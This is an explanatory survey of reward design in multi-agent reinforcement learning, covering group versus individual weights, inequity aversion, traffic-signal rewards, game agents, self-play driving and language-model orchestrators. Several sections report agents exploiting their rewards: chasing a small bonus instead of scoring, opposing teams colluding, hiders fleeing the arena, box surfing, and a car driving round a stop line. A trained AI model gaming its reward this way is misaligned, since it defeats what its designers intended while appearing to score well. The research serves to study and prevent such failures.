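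Designers can combine shaping with difference rewards. Devlin and colleagues tested this in a beach version of the bar problem, in which 100 agents choose among five sections that are each best with seven people. Selfish rewards did badly, team rewards did better, and difference rewards did better still. Adding a potential made the agents converge 23.8 times faster than with difference rewards alone. That figure overstates the benefit, because the potential gave each agent a bonus for moving to its own place in an ideal arrangement: seven on each of four sections, and the other 72 on the fifth. A designer who knew the ideal arrangement could assign the agents to sections directly. A second method, which didn't require this knowledge, used the value the group would have without the agent as the potential. It clearly beat the plain team reward, but not the team reward with the hand-made potential.

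### When the group objective is wrong

All these results take G as given. A factored reward ties each agent to G, and a learnable one helps agents raise G faster, so a reward with both properties increases the optimisation pressure on any error in G. Suppose the crowding penalty in the attendance example was a mistake, and each extra person is really worth 1 even in a full room. Equal sharing, the badly aligned reward, leads all ten agents to attend, for a true value of 10, while the difference reward leads only six to attend, for a true value of 6.

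The same doubt applies to the best result in the bar problem. The arrangement that scores 13.05 puts 132 of the 168 agents in a bar so full that their night is worth practically nothing. G adds up the value of the nights regardless of who enjoys them. A designer who cared most about the worst-off agent would choose the even spread, where every agent's night is poor but not completely worthless. The equal-share reward, which came last in the experiment, produces that spread.

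## How do weights between self-interest and group interest change behaviour?

Difference rewards require a designer to work out what the group would have achieved without each agent's action. A simpler method extends the weight λ used for the two warehouse robots to larger groups. It trains each agent on (1 − w) times its own payoff plus w times the group's average payoff, so w = 1 gives a team reward. How much cooperation a given w produces depends on the game and the number of agents.

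### A threshold that moves with group size

In the linear public goods game, each of n agents has one unit, which it can keep or contribute. The game multiplies all contributions by m, a number between 1 and n, and divides the result equally among all the agents. An agent that contributes gives up 1 and gets back m/n, so its own payoff changes by m/n − 1, which is negative. The group's total rises by m − 1, so its average rises by (m − 1)/n. Contributing therefore changes the agent's reward by

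(1 − w)(m/n − 1) + w(m − 1)/n,

which is positive only if

w > (n − m)/(n − 1).

With m = 2, the threshold is 2/3 for four agents and 8/9 for ten. At w = 0.7, all the agents in the group of four contribute and end up with 2 units each, while nobody in the group of ten contributes and each agent ends up with 1. So a designer who tunes w on a small group can lose all cooperation by adding agents, even if the reward function stays the same. Small changes in w may also have no effect, since four agents behave the same at 0.1 as at 0.6.

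Much of this sensitivity comes from using the average. Each other agent's payoff has a weight of only w/n, which shrinks as the group grows, while the agent's own payoff has a total weight of 1 − w + w/n. Contributing raises an agent's reward if the ratio of the first weight to the second exceeds (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). For m = 2, this threshold is 0.33 with four agents, 0.44 with ten, and always below 0.5. A designer who adds half of every other agent's payoff to an agent's own would therefore get full cooperation in a group of any size. The designer still has to know m, because at m = 1.2 the threshold approaches 0.83 in large groups.

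### Harvest and Cleanup

Research on this weight repeatedly uses two richer games, Harvest and Cleanup. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Five agents move around a grid, each seeing only the area near it, and earn a reward of 1 for every apple they collect. An agent can also fine another, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

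In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples. At each step, the chance that an apple reappears in an empty spot is 5% if there are at least three apples nearby, 2% if there are two, and 0.5% if there is one. Agents that take every apple in an area therefore stop regrowth there for the rest of the episode. But an agent that leaves the last few apples may lose them to another agent.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field that depends on water from elsewhere on the map. Waste builds up in the water and slows apple growth, and above a certain level it stops growth. Each episode starts above that level. An agent has to leave the field to clean the water and earns no reward for cleaning, while the agents that stay behind collect the apples.

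Harvest thus requires agents to hold back, and Cleanup requires them to do unpaid work. Ordinary selfish learners fail at both.

### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues didn't use a group average. They adapted a model of inequity aversion by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which an agent's reward is its own payoff minus two penalties:

- α times the average amount by which the others are ahead of it (envy)
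- β times the average amount by which it is ahead of the others (guilt)

Agents collect apples at different times, so the comparison uses a running total in which each reward counts for less over time. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. These values are hard to compare with w because a single apple affects the penalties for many steps.

Guilt solved the Cleanup game. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned and the group collected many apples. Envy didn't help there, because fining an agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive to it. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five could make the harvest sustainable by fining those who took too much. However, the fines used up much of what the group gained.

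The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties. This suggests that guilt and envy helped partly by giving agents an immediate signal of harm that would otherwise appear much later. The penalties act somewhat like shaping rewards, but they aren't potential-based, so they can also change the equilibria.

Guilt worked only when most of the group had it, and Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable". The public goods game with four agents and m = 2 shows how one selfish agent can stop guilty agents from contributing. If the other three contribute, an agent that keeps its unit gains 0.5 but ends up 1 ahead of each of them. With a guilt weight of 0.6, its penalty is 0.6, so it contributes. If one of the three is selfish, an agent that keeps its unit is ahead of only two others. Its penalty falls to 0.4, less than the 0.5 it gains, so it stops contributing,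 and the other guilty agents do the same.

A high fixed w makes cooperation harder to disrupt but easier to exploit. Agents trained with w = 0.7 would keep contributing regardless of what the others did. Three of them with one selfish partner would get 1.5 each, and the selfish agent would get 2.5. The three would still do better than if nobody contributed. But a lone contributor among three selfish agents would get 0.5, half of what it would have by keeping its unit.

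### Team spirit

OpenAI used the same weight w, under the name "team spirit", to train OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the five-a-side video game Dota 2 in 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the weight rose from 0.3 to 1 in the original training run, which lasted about ten months. In a second run of about two months, it started at 0.3 and rose to 0.8 from about day 13. That run matched the skill of the first before the planned increase to 1.

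OpenAI wanted to end with w = 1, since only the team's success matters. It started training with a lower w because a player's own reward gives a clearer signal while the player is learning basic skills. Suppose a skill affects only the player's own payoff, and the payoffs of all five players fluctuate independently by the same amount. Compared with w = 0, the player needs about 1.02 times as much experience to detect the skill's effect at w = 0.3, 1.8 times as much at 0.8, and 5 times as much at 1. But at w = 0, a player gets no signal about a skill that helps only its teammates.

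OpenAI's short comparison runs fit this account. Players with w = 0 learned fastest at first, but those with w = 0.3 and w = 0.5 soon overtook them. OpenAI expected w = 1 to be best later, but the comparison covered only early training.

Changing w also changed the balance between the terms of the reward. Some terms, such as −1 for dying, went only to the player concerned, while others, such as 2.25 for destroying one of the enemy's outer towers, went to all five players. A death lowered the player's reward by 0.76 at w = 0.3 but by only 0.2 at w = 1, while the tower added 2.25 to each player's reward at any w. On these two terms alone, a tower offset about three of a player's own deaths at the start of training and about eleven at the end. When some terms are individual and others shared, a designer can't tune the weights between terms separately from the weight between agents.

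Agents can also fail to learn to cooperate when their interests fully coincide. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) put two agents in a small grid with two locked doors and one key. Each agent gets a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger one if both doors open. The first agent must therefore drop the key after using it, and it loses nothing by doing so. But the second agent can't tell whether another agent left the key for it.

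Agents trained with several learning algorithms, including some designed for credit assignment in cooperative groups, opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. When each agent also received its own last action as input, those trained with a basic policy-gradient method often learned to pass on the key, though results varied widely between runs. Agents trained with the specialised multi-agent methods still failed. The reward already favoured cooperation, so the remedy was to give agents better information about their own past behaviour.

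### Choosing how to divide the reward

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) borrowed social value orientation from psychology. They gave each agent a target for how reward should be divided between itself and the others, expressed as an angle. A target of 0° means all the reward goes to the agent, 45° means the agent gets as much as the others get on average, and 90° means all the reward goes to the others. The agent receives its own payoff minus a penalty for the difference between the target angle and the actual one. McKee and colleagues left out the competitive orientation that psychologists also recognise, which *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes as maximising the difference between one's own outcome and other people's.

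They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table gives the group's total return, with an equality score in brackets that is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent earns everything:

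| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

The populations at 45° did little better than the selfish ones. An agent with this target angle is penalised for unequal rewards, but not when everyone earns equally little. By contrast, w gives an agent more reward whenever the others earn more.

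In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists earned the most reward but divided it very unequally. Even when every agent wants the reward to go to others, some agents have to collect it. Most agents specialised in helping, and a few in eating apples. McKee and colleagues warn that total return, the usual measure of success in this field, can hide such inequality.

In Cleanup, the mixed population with an average target angle of 75° earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists and shared it far more equally. McKee and colleagues credit the diversity of targets, but they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the average angle may explain much of the gain. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets slightly raised the median return in HarvestPatch when the average was high, but they found no significant effect in Cleanup.

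A plain team reward can produce the same inequality. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) trained teams of pursuers to catch an evader. The teams learned sophisticated coordination only with a shared reward, but they learned strategies in which one member made most of the captures.

### Letting the agents learn the weights

In *D3C*, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020) let agents adjust their weights during training. An agent's weights set how it divides its own reward among the group, and it begins by keeping 99%. It then tries a slightly different division for a while, and moves away from that division if its return falls. Agents only redistribute reward, so the total stays the same. The method aims to reduce the price of anarchy, which is the group's total loss in its worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total loss it could achieve.

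One test used a road network with four drivers. Two routes lead to the destination, and if two drivers take each, everyone arrives in 65 minutes. When a shortcut is added between the routes, taking it is faster for any single driver whatever the others do, so all four take it and the journey lengthens to 80 minutes. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23. Drivers who learned to count each other's travel times as partly their own got close to the 65-minute average. With a fixed w, the designer would have needed a value above 0.92 to stop drivers from leaving the two-and-two split. The threshold for four agents in the public goods game was 0.67, so the right weight depends on the game even when the group size is the same.

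In Cleanup with five agents, agents trained directly on total return always settled into the same roles, with two cleaning and three eating. The agents that learned their own weights took turns, and each earned something. They also earned more than selfish learners, individually and as a group.

Selfish agents don't always benefit from partners who share their losses. Gemp and colleagues prove this for a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player decides separately how to treat every other player. If two of three players share their losses and the third is selfish, the sharers lose 1.5 each and the selfish player loses 2.5. If all three are selfish, each loses 2. The sharers can cooperate with each other and exclude the selfish player, which they can't do in the public goods game because everyone gets an equal part of every contribution.

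*Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) replaces D3C's goal of total welfare with other goals. In the road network, drivers trained to reduce both average journey time and inequality had shorter journeys than drivers trained on journey time alone, apparently because the inequality term made the good solution easier to find.

Kwon and colleagues also tested Cleanup with seven agents. A plain team reward led two or three agents to clean constantly while the rest ate. When the goal was welfare plus equality, the agents learned weights that gave about the same total return, divided much more equally. With welfare alone as the goal, the agents harvested poorly, although the original method had improved welfare with five agents. They averaged only three runs, so this difference may not be reliable. The agents trained for welfare plus equality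 also earned the most on average when they met unfamiliar partners, some of them free riders. Kwon and colleagues suspect this was because the agents had learned to take turns.

Sharing rewards cannot produce every outcome. Kwon and colleagues study a two-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player chooses a level of cooperation between 0 and 1. If the players only redistribute their losses, they must both end up below 0.5, both above it, or both exactly at it. So no choice of weights makes one player cooperate at 0.8 and the other at 0.2. They can reach such an outcome only if their training signals can leave out some of the losses.

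Even a designer who cares only about total welfare has to measure it correctly. Gemp and colleagues give an example in which agent 1 chooses x and loses x², while agent 2 chooses y and loses y² − 1.1x². The total loss is y² − 0.1x², so agents that minimise it make x as large as they can, and agent 1's loss grows without limit. If the designer is mistaken and agent 1 really loses 2x², the true total is y² + 0.9x², which is lowest when x and y are both zero. Agents trained on the mistaken total still increase x, so the true total loss grows without limit. D3C stops when x² is about 1.08, for a true total loss of about 1. Selfish agents choose zero, which is best for the group, because agent 1's own loss is lowest at zero whether that loss is x² or 2x².

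## What new failures appear when several agents exploit a proxy?

Suppose four warehouse robots earn a reward for short charging stops and share a circuit that can supply 100 kilowatts. Each robot draws 30 kilowatts when charging at full speed. The circuit can support three at once, so a designer who tests the robots one at a time finds nothing wrong. If all four learn to charge at full speed and arrive together, the circuit trips and none of them charges. The attendance example had the same structure, since a sixth visitor adds value but a seventh reduces it.

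Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term accidental steering for a failure that several agents cause together but none could cause alone. In the simplest model, each agent i can raise a metric by α_i. The metric tracks the goal up to a limit a, and further gains harm the goal. Each α_i is smaller than a, but their sum is larger, so the agents' combined effect can push the metric past the limit.

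### Manheim's five categories

Manheim defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that could do well harms its own outcome because of what other agents do, and distinguishes five kinds:

| Category | What happens | Examples Manheim gives |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents together change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate | Pricing programs on Amazon, overfishing |
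| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals clash | Scientists competing for grants |
| Adversarial misalignment | An opponent exploits gaps in another agent's model of the world | Traders who provoke others into buying or selling |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent supplies false data or hides true data | Poisoned training data, fake reviews |
| Goal co-option | An opponent changes another agent's reward, labels or output | Flipped training labels |

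In the Amazon case, two programs that set prices by simple formulas raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. If one seller always sets its price at 1.25 times the other's, and the other always sets its price at 0.99 times the first one's, each round multiplies both prices by about 1.24. A $50 book then costs about $18 million after 60 rounds, although either rule would be harmless against a seller with a fixed price. Both programs were automated agents, but neither was trained.

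Manheim's evidence from trained systems is mostly about deliberate attacks. Researchers poisoned the data of systems that learn online, and severely damaged a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) by changing a limited number of its training labels. In these studies a person designed the attack, and no two agents learned alongside each other. Manheim's examples of coordination failure come from human institutions. Manheim also defines a failure in which an opponent rewrites another agent's reward function or intercepts its output, but gives no example. Experiments with reinforcement learning agents fill some of these gaps, especially for coordination failure.

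### Agents that meet for the first time

In *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) built two small grid worlds where agents that succeed alone fail when put together. Each agent gets −1 for every step and 50 for every target it reaches. Some agents are planners, which compute a greedy route from a map. Others are learners, which are trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and observe only their own position and that of the nearest target. Altmann and colleagues trained each learner separately and then put two together, as a factory might combine robots from different suppliers.

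In the first world, two agents should collect coins placed along a quarter circle. The left agent is equally far from the top coin and the bottom-right coin. If it heads for the bottom-right coin, the other agent gets there first because it starts four steps closer. The same thing happens at each later coin, so the left agent follows the other and collects nothing. With five coins, the pair takes 20 steps.

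In the second world, each agent has to reach a target in the other's room, and both start at the same distance from the only door. They arrive at the door together and block each other until the episode ends at 30 steps, so neither reaches its target.

The reward weights rank the doorway outcomes correctly, giving −30 to a deadlocked agent and 37 to one that reaches its target in 13 steps. Changing the ratio of step penalty to target reward would not have prevented the deadlock. As long as steps are penalized and targets are rewarded, an agent trained alone does best by taking the shortest route, and the two agents' shortest routes meet at the door.

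Altmann and colleagues fixed the planners by making the penalty for each step depend on the agent's position. In the coin world, a step in row y carries a penalty of 0.55 + 0.05y, which breaks the tie in favour of the upper coin. In the two rooms, a more complicated formula sends one agent by a longer route, so the other gets through the door first. The planners then reached both targets in 16.8 steps on average.

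For the learners, Altmann and colleagues instead changed the observations so that a coin appears further away if another agent stands on the path to it. In the two rooms, they gave one agent an extra target that forces a two-step detour, and the pair finished in 13 steps. In 20 random coin layouts, 15 of which had produced the chasing behaviour, the repairs saved both kinds of agent at least four steps on average.

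These averages leave out training runs that failed. One of the ten runs in the coin world did not converge, and neither did four of the ten in the two rooms. The location-dependent cost also goes beyond changing a weight, because it adds a term unrelated to the task. Someone who had watched the agents collide chose it to fit that floor plan, and moving the door would probably require a different formula.

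Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that missing information was part of the problem, since an agent cannot give way to another agent it cannot observe. Separate training also contributed, because neither agent ever experienced a deadlock and so could not learn to avoid one. The study is good evidence about combining separately trained agents, but it provides little evidence about whether the same weights would fail if the agents had trained together and could see each other.

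### Traffic lights that pass the queue along

Traffic lights were an early practical case of hand-chosen reward weights in a multi-agent system. The goal is short journeys, but the effect of one green light on journey times is hard to measure, so designers based each light's reward on a weighted sum of queue length, waiting time, delay and similar quantities. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019) observed in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* that small changes in these weights could produce dramatically different results, and that nobody had a principled way to choose them.

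They dropped the sum and penalised queue length alone. At a single junction this matches the goal closely. Each car in the queue adds one second of waiting for every second it stands there, so the queue lengths added up over time give the total waiting time. Average journey time is this total divided by the number of cars, plus the time the drive would take on an empty road. In a simulation with steady traffic, the rewards compared as follows:

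| Terms in the reward | Average travel time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Queue length | 31.66 |
| Queue length and number of vehicles | 33.46 |
| Queue length and average waiting time | 34.85 |
| Queue length and delay | 40.02 |
| Delay | 105.57 |

Zheng and colleagues tuned the weights of the mixed rewards by cross-validation, but the mixtures still did worse. Removing terms can evidently work better than tuning their weights, at least when one term already captures the goal.

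With several junctions in a row, the queue at one light no longer measures how well traffic flows. Suppose the roads before and after a light each hold eight cars. Letting two cars through cuts the light's own queue to six and raises the next one to ten. The light's reward goes up although just as many cars are waiting, so the reward isn't factored, in the sense used earlier.

*PressLight* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses a measure called pressure, which depends on the difference between the number of cars before and after the junction, relative to each road's capacity. If the two roads in the example have equal capacity, the difference is zero at first and grows to four when the two cars move forward, leaving six cars before the junction and ten after it. Releasing the cars therefore does not help the light minimise pressure.

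Wei and colleagues tested this on six junctions with heavy traffic. They first let each light observe the roads leading out of its junction and where the cars were on each road, which cut the average travel time by 33 seconds in constant traffic and 62 seconds in peak traffic. They then replaced the hand-weighted reward with pressure and changed nothing else. This cut the average travel time from 200.28 to 160.48 seconds in constant traffic and from 196.34 to 184.51 seconds in peak traffic. Most of the improvement in peak traffic therefore came from the added observations.

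Zheng and colleagues' simpler reward also beat the hand-weighted alternatives on networks of real junctions, where each light was responsible only for its own queue, although the methods differed in other ways too. A reward that isn't factored can still be better than one with badly chosen weights.

### Bonuses, truces and running away

Video games provide clearer cases of exploitation. In Ubisoft's game Roller Champions, two teams of three skate round an oval arena, carry a ball past a series of checkpoints and then try to score. Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020) trained computer players for the game in *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*. Every team member received a reward of 2 for each point the team scored and smaller rewards for checkpoints.

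The designers also wanted players to skate on the walls, so they gave the player with the ball a bonus of up to 0.003, a small fraction of a point, for doing so. The agents stopped trying to score and collected the bonus instead. Each training episode lasted until a goal, so scoring would also have ended the bonuses. A bonus for passing the ball had a similar effect. Agents trained without either bonus still learned to skate on the walls and pass, because both help to win.

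A lone agent could have made the same mistake, as the robot that held on to its parcel did, but a truce between opponents requires at least two agents. Iskander and colleagues could penalise each team for the other team's rewards, scaling the penalty by a multiplier m. If the teams earn a and b before penalties, their final rewards are a − mb and b − ma, which add up to (1 − m)(a + b). When m = 1, the sum is always zero, so no arrangement can benefit both teams, but when m = 0, both can gain by taking turns letting each other score.

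Iskander and colleagues report that, without penalties, self-play helped prevent the two enemy teams from colluding. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, often including older ones. The older copies probably helped because they had not learned the same way of colluding. This collusion doesn't fit Manheim's definition well, since both teams do well by their own rewards and only the designer loses.

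Setting the weight m to 1 would have ruled out a truce, but it also made the agents cautious and defensive, and they never attempted goals worth several points. At m = 0.5 they balanced attack and defence. At m = 0 they quickly learned to attempt the bigger goals but took longer to defend well. Ubisoft wanted opponents that were fun to play against, so m = 1 was not the best weight for the game.

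Agents may also leave the game. In OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. At each step the hiders got 1 if all were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. Some hiders ran out of the arena with a box as a shield. According to Packt Hub, a technology site, this happened only rarely, when leaving the play area carried no penalty.

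Baker and colleagues set a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. An agent gains 2 per step by staying hidden instead of being seen. A penalty of 10 at every step outside therefore makes running away a net loss, but the gains from hiding would offset a single penalty of 10 after five steps. Even when nobody wants a behaviour, the weight of its penalty has to account for how much the agent can gain from it.

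### Free-riding under a team reward

Agents free-ride when they share in benefits that others worked for, as selfish agents do in the public goods game. They can also free-ride under a team reward that counts every cost correctly.

Suppose a fallen box blocks the aisle. Any robot can clear it, which adds 1 to the team reward, but each robot that tries uses energy worth 0.2. The robots decide at the same moment, so a robot gains by trying only if the chance that no other robot tries is above 0.2. In the equilibrium where all robots behave alike, that chance is exactly 0.2. With two robots, each stays away 20% of the time, and the box remains in 4% of cases. With ten robots, these figures rise to about 84% and 17%.

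Adding robots has made it more likely that nobody clears the box, although no weight is wrong. In the better equilibria, one particular robot always clears it, but the reward does not determine which robot should.

Learning can produce idle agents in another way. Suppose robot A delivers ten parcels per shift when robot B stands still. While B is learning, it delivers one parcel but gets in A's way, so A delivers only seven and the team total falls to eight. If both were skilled, they would deliver 18. B's early attempts all lower the team reward, so B learns to stand still, and it still receives credit for ten parcels.

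Recorded cases resemble free-riding but don't match it exactly. Iskander and colleagues found that shared rewards made their agents prone to "superstition", meaning that an agent learns to repeat actions unrelated to the reward. They countered it by using more experience for each update. In early versions with penalties, the agents eventually learned to take no actions at all, until the developers blocked actions that were impossible at the time. Because the whole team was idle, no agent was free-riding on the others' work.

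A team reward could hide the fact that one agent contributes nothing. In the coin world of Altmann and colleagues, one agent trails behind its partner and collects nothing, which is obvious from its individual reward. Under a team reward, both agents would have the same score, and the designer would have to watch them move to find out which one was failing to collect coins.

### Optimisation pressure from other learners

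As agents learn, they change which behaviours earn reward for the others, so an agent's reward can come under new optimisation pressure even if its weights stay the same. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that in self-play for driving, the surrounding traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves, which creates harder situations that nobody had to design.

Hide-and-seek shows how late such pressure can expose a flaw. The strategies appeared at roughly these points in training:

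| Episodes played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| At first | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb in |
| 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena before building |
| 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and "surf" it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes first |

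The simulator always allowed an agent to "surf" by grabbing the box it was standing on and moving with it. Seekers had little use for surfing while they could carry a ramp to the shelter. It became valuable once the hiders locked the ramps away, and the seekers eventually discovered it. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the final stage. A designer who stopped checking after 300 million episodes would have missed the flaw, even though the reward had stayed the same from the start.

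Whether surfing counts as reward hacking depends on what the designers wanted. OpenAI was studying whether competition leads to complex tool use, and surfing is an impressive example of it. But as a simulation of hide-and-seek, the environment was broken. The reward can't be used to decide between these views, since it depended only on who was visible. A reward curve is also not a reliable measure of progress in such a game, because both teams can improve while their scores stay level.

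A teammate's behavior can also weaken a weight's effect. In the aisle, suppose B goes with probability p. If A goes too, its average reward is 1 − p(0.5 + c), where c is the size of the collision penalty. If A waits, it gets 0, so waiting is better only when c exceeds 1/p − 0.5. The penalty must exceed 0.5 if B always goes, 1.5 if B goes half the time, as an untrained robot might, and 9.5 if B has learned to give way nine times out of ten.

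With the correct penalty of 0.8, A learns to go while B is still acting at random, and B then learns to wait. This works well for the pair, because one robot gets through and they never collide. But A has learned to drive into the aisle without checking. If the warehouse replaces B with a robot that also always goes, the two collide every time until at least one of them learns to wait, even though the collision weight is unchanged and still correct.

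An opponent that doesn't learn can make weights look safer than they are. Ghiya and Sycara (2020), in *Learning Complex Multi-Agent Policies in Presence of an Adversary*, trained a team to cover several landmarks while concealing from an adversary which one was valuable. The adversary followed a fixed rule and went to the landmark with an agent closest to it. The team's reward combined coverage and deception, with weights that added up to 1. For teams of two, the results were:

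| Weight on deception | Steps with close coverage | Steps in which the adversary chose the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38.5 | 19.8 |
| 0.2 | 36.0 | 18.0 |
| 0.3 | 29.2 | 14.5 |
| 0.4 | 14.4 | 11.6 |

Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.4 halved coverage for a modest gain in deception, and at 0.5 the team learned no reasonable behaviour. So the usable range of weights was narrow even with a fixed opponent. The team deceived the adversary by having the agent assigned to the valuable landmark stop slightly short of it. An adversary that kept learning could come to treat that gap as a clue, and the deception term would then reward behaviour that no longer deceived it. Ghiya and Sycara also tried a learning adversary, but report results only for the one with a fixed rule.

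### Self-play driving with random weights

Gigaflow, a large self-play system for automated driving from 2025, gives every simulated car its own randomly drawn reward weights and supplies them to the policy as an input. One network thus learns many driving styles, and the designer picks a style after training. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained smaller models this way on a detailed map of Tartu, an Estonian city where they hope to use the models on real roads.

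One failure had little to do with other drivers. The reward penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane leading into the junction, so the policy sometimes drove round it in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. Most of the rest arose because the test simulator defined a violation differently from the training reward. In these tests every weight was at its maximum, and the red-light penalty equalled the reward for four waypoints. A higher penalty would only have made the detour more worthwhile, so the error lies in how the penalty term was defined, not in its weight.

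One agent's reward weights can affect another agent's safety. Sisask and colleagues sampled each car's collision weight uniformly between 0 and 1. Cars with a weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. A pair with such a car was therefore roughly four times as likely to collide as a pair without one. When one car's weight was that low, the other car's weight made little difference. By contrast, cars whose weight for leaving the road was above 0.25 all avoided the edge about equally well. A designer can make a car stay on the road by adjusting its own weight, but cannot protect it from other cars in the same way.

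Cars trained together may also develop conventions that other drivers don't share. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter. The cars used some other rule to decide who goes first, which works well as long as everyone follows it.

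It worked less well among unfamiliar drivers. On test routes in the simulator CARLA, the trained car sometimes pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car. Both braked, and neither did anything to end the standoff. This is the same deadlock as in the doorway, even though the driver had trained on the equivalent of at least 57 years of traffic. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles. *SPACeR* (2025) raises a similar concern that drivers trained only to maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

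Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, measured this dependence on familiar partners. They trained a policy by self-play with a simple reward for reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road. They then tested it and three other driving programs in 1,000 difficult situations, with different kinds of surrounding traffic. Scores run from 0 to 100:

| Program under test | Traffic from the self-play policy | Traffic that follows simple rules | Difference |
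|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 12.8 |
| SMART, which imitates recorded drivers | 33.3 | 27.7 | 5.6 |
| PDM, a rule-based planner | 29.1 | 24.0 | 5.1 |
| IDM, a simpler rule-based planner | 20.5 | 15.1 | 5.5 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to the opponents they trained with. The table supports this, but less strongly than its first row suggests. The other three programs also scored 5 to 6 points lower in the rule-based traffic, so that traffic was harder to drive in. The self-play policy's score fell about 7 points more than theirs, and this extra drop is better evidence of overfitting. The self-play policy still did best of the four among unfamiliar cars.

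Larger systems may depend less on familiar partners. Gigaflow scored 93 on one of the CARLA benchmarks, compared with 30 and 29 for the two models of Sisask and colleagues, and it had few collisions with traffic it had never trained with. But its network is about ten times as large as theirs and it trained on the benchmark's maps, so it is hard to tell how much the random reward weights contributed.

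Even with random weights, the designer still has to set the range for each weight by hand, and with it the mix of drivers that every car learns to expect. With collision weights spread evenly from 0 to 1, one car in ten is nearly indifferent to crashing. A narrower range would make the simulated roads safer, but the cars would get less practice at avoiding bad drivers.

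## What happens when the agents are language models?

A language-model agent is a language model that can take actions such as searching the web, running code or messaging other agents. Developers now train teams of these agents with reinforcement learning. The policy is the model, its actions are the text it writes, and much of the reward usually comes from checking the final answer.

Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, sorts the rewards for teams of language models into eight families. Seven are single signals, such as the team's result, each agent's result, the use of tools, or how well one agent organises the others. The eighth is a weighted sum of the rest, and is the usual choice in the larger systems Zhang discusses. In Zhang's collection of 84 works up to May 2026, people tuned every such set of weights by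 hand, and Zhang found no method that rebalanced the weights during training in response to measurements. Zhang chose the works by judgement, so the collection can't show how common hand-tuning is across the field.

Some designers keep the weights constant. *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains an agent to make several tool calls at once, uses 1, 0.5 and 0.25 for its three reward components. It first rescales each component within a group of attempts at the same problem, so the weights apply to standard deviations rather than raw points. If the first component has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second 0.01, a raw point of the second counts 25 times as much as one of the first, even though the second has half the weight.

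### A reward for delegating

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, changes its weights during training. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its technical report on a model of that name, it describes an orchestrator that divides a task, creates subagents to work on the parts and combines their results. The orchestrator's reward is

r = r_perf + λ1 r_parallel + λ2 r_finish.

The first term measures how well the whole task turned out. The second rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and the third for the share of subagents that complete their subtasks.

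Only the orchestrator learns. The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and training treats their answers as part of the environment. Moonshot says it chose this design because training all the agents together is unstable, and because credit assignment is ambiguous when a correct final answer doesn't mean that every subagent did well. With a single learner, the swarm avoids the failures that arise when several learners adapt to each other, but it can still exploit its reward.

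The following invented numbers show what each weight does. Let r_parallel be the number of subagents divided by ten, and r_finish the share that finish, or zero if there are none:

| Orchestrator's behaviour | r_perf | r_parallel | r_finish | Both weights 0 | λ1 = 0.3, λ2 = 0 | Both weights 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Divides the task clumsily | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
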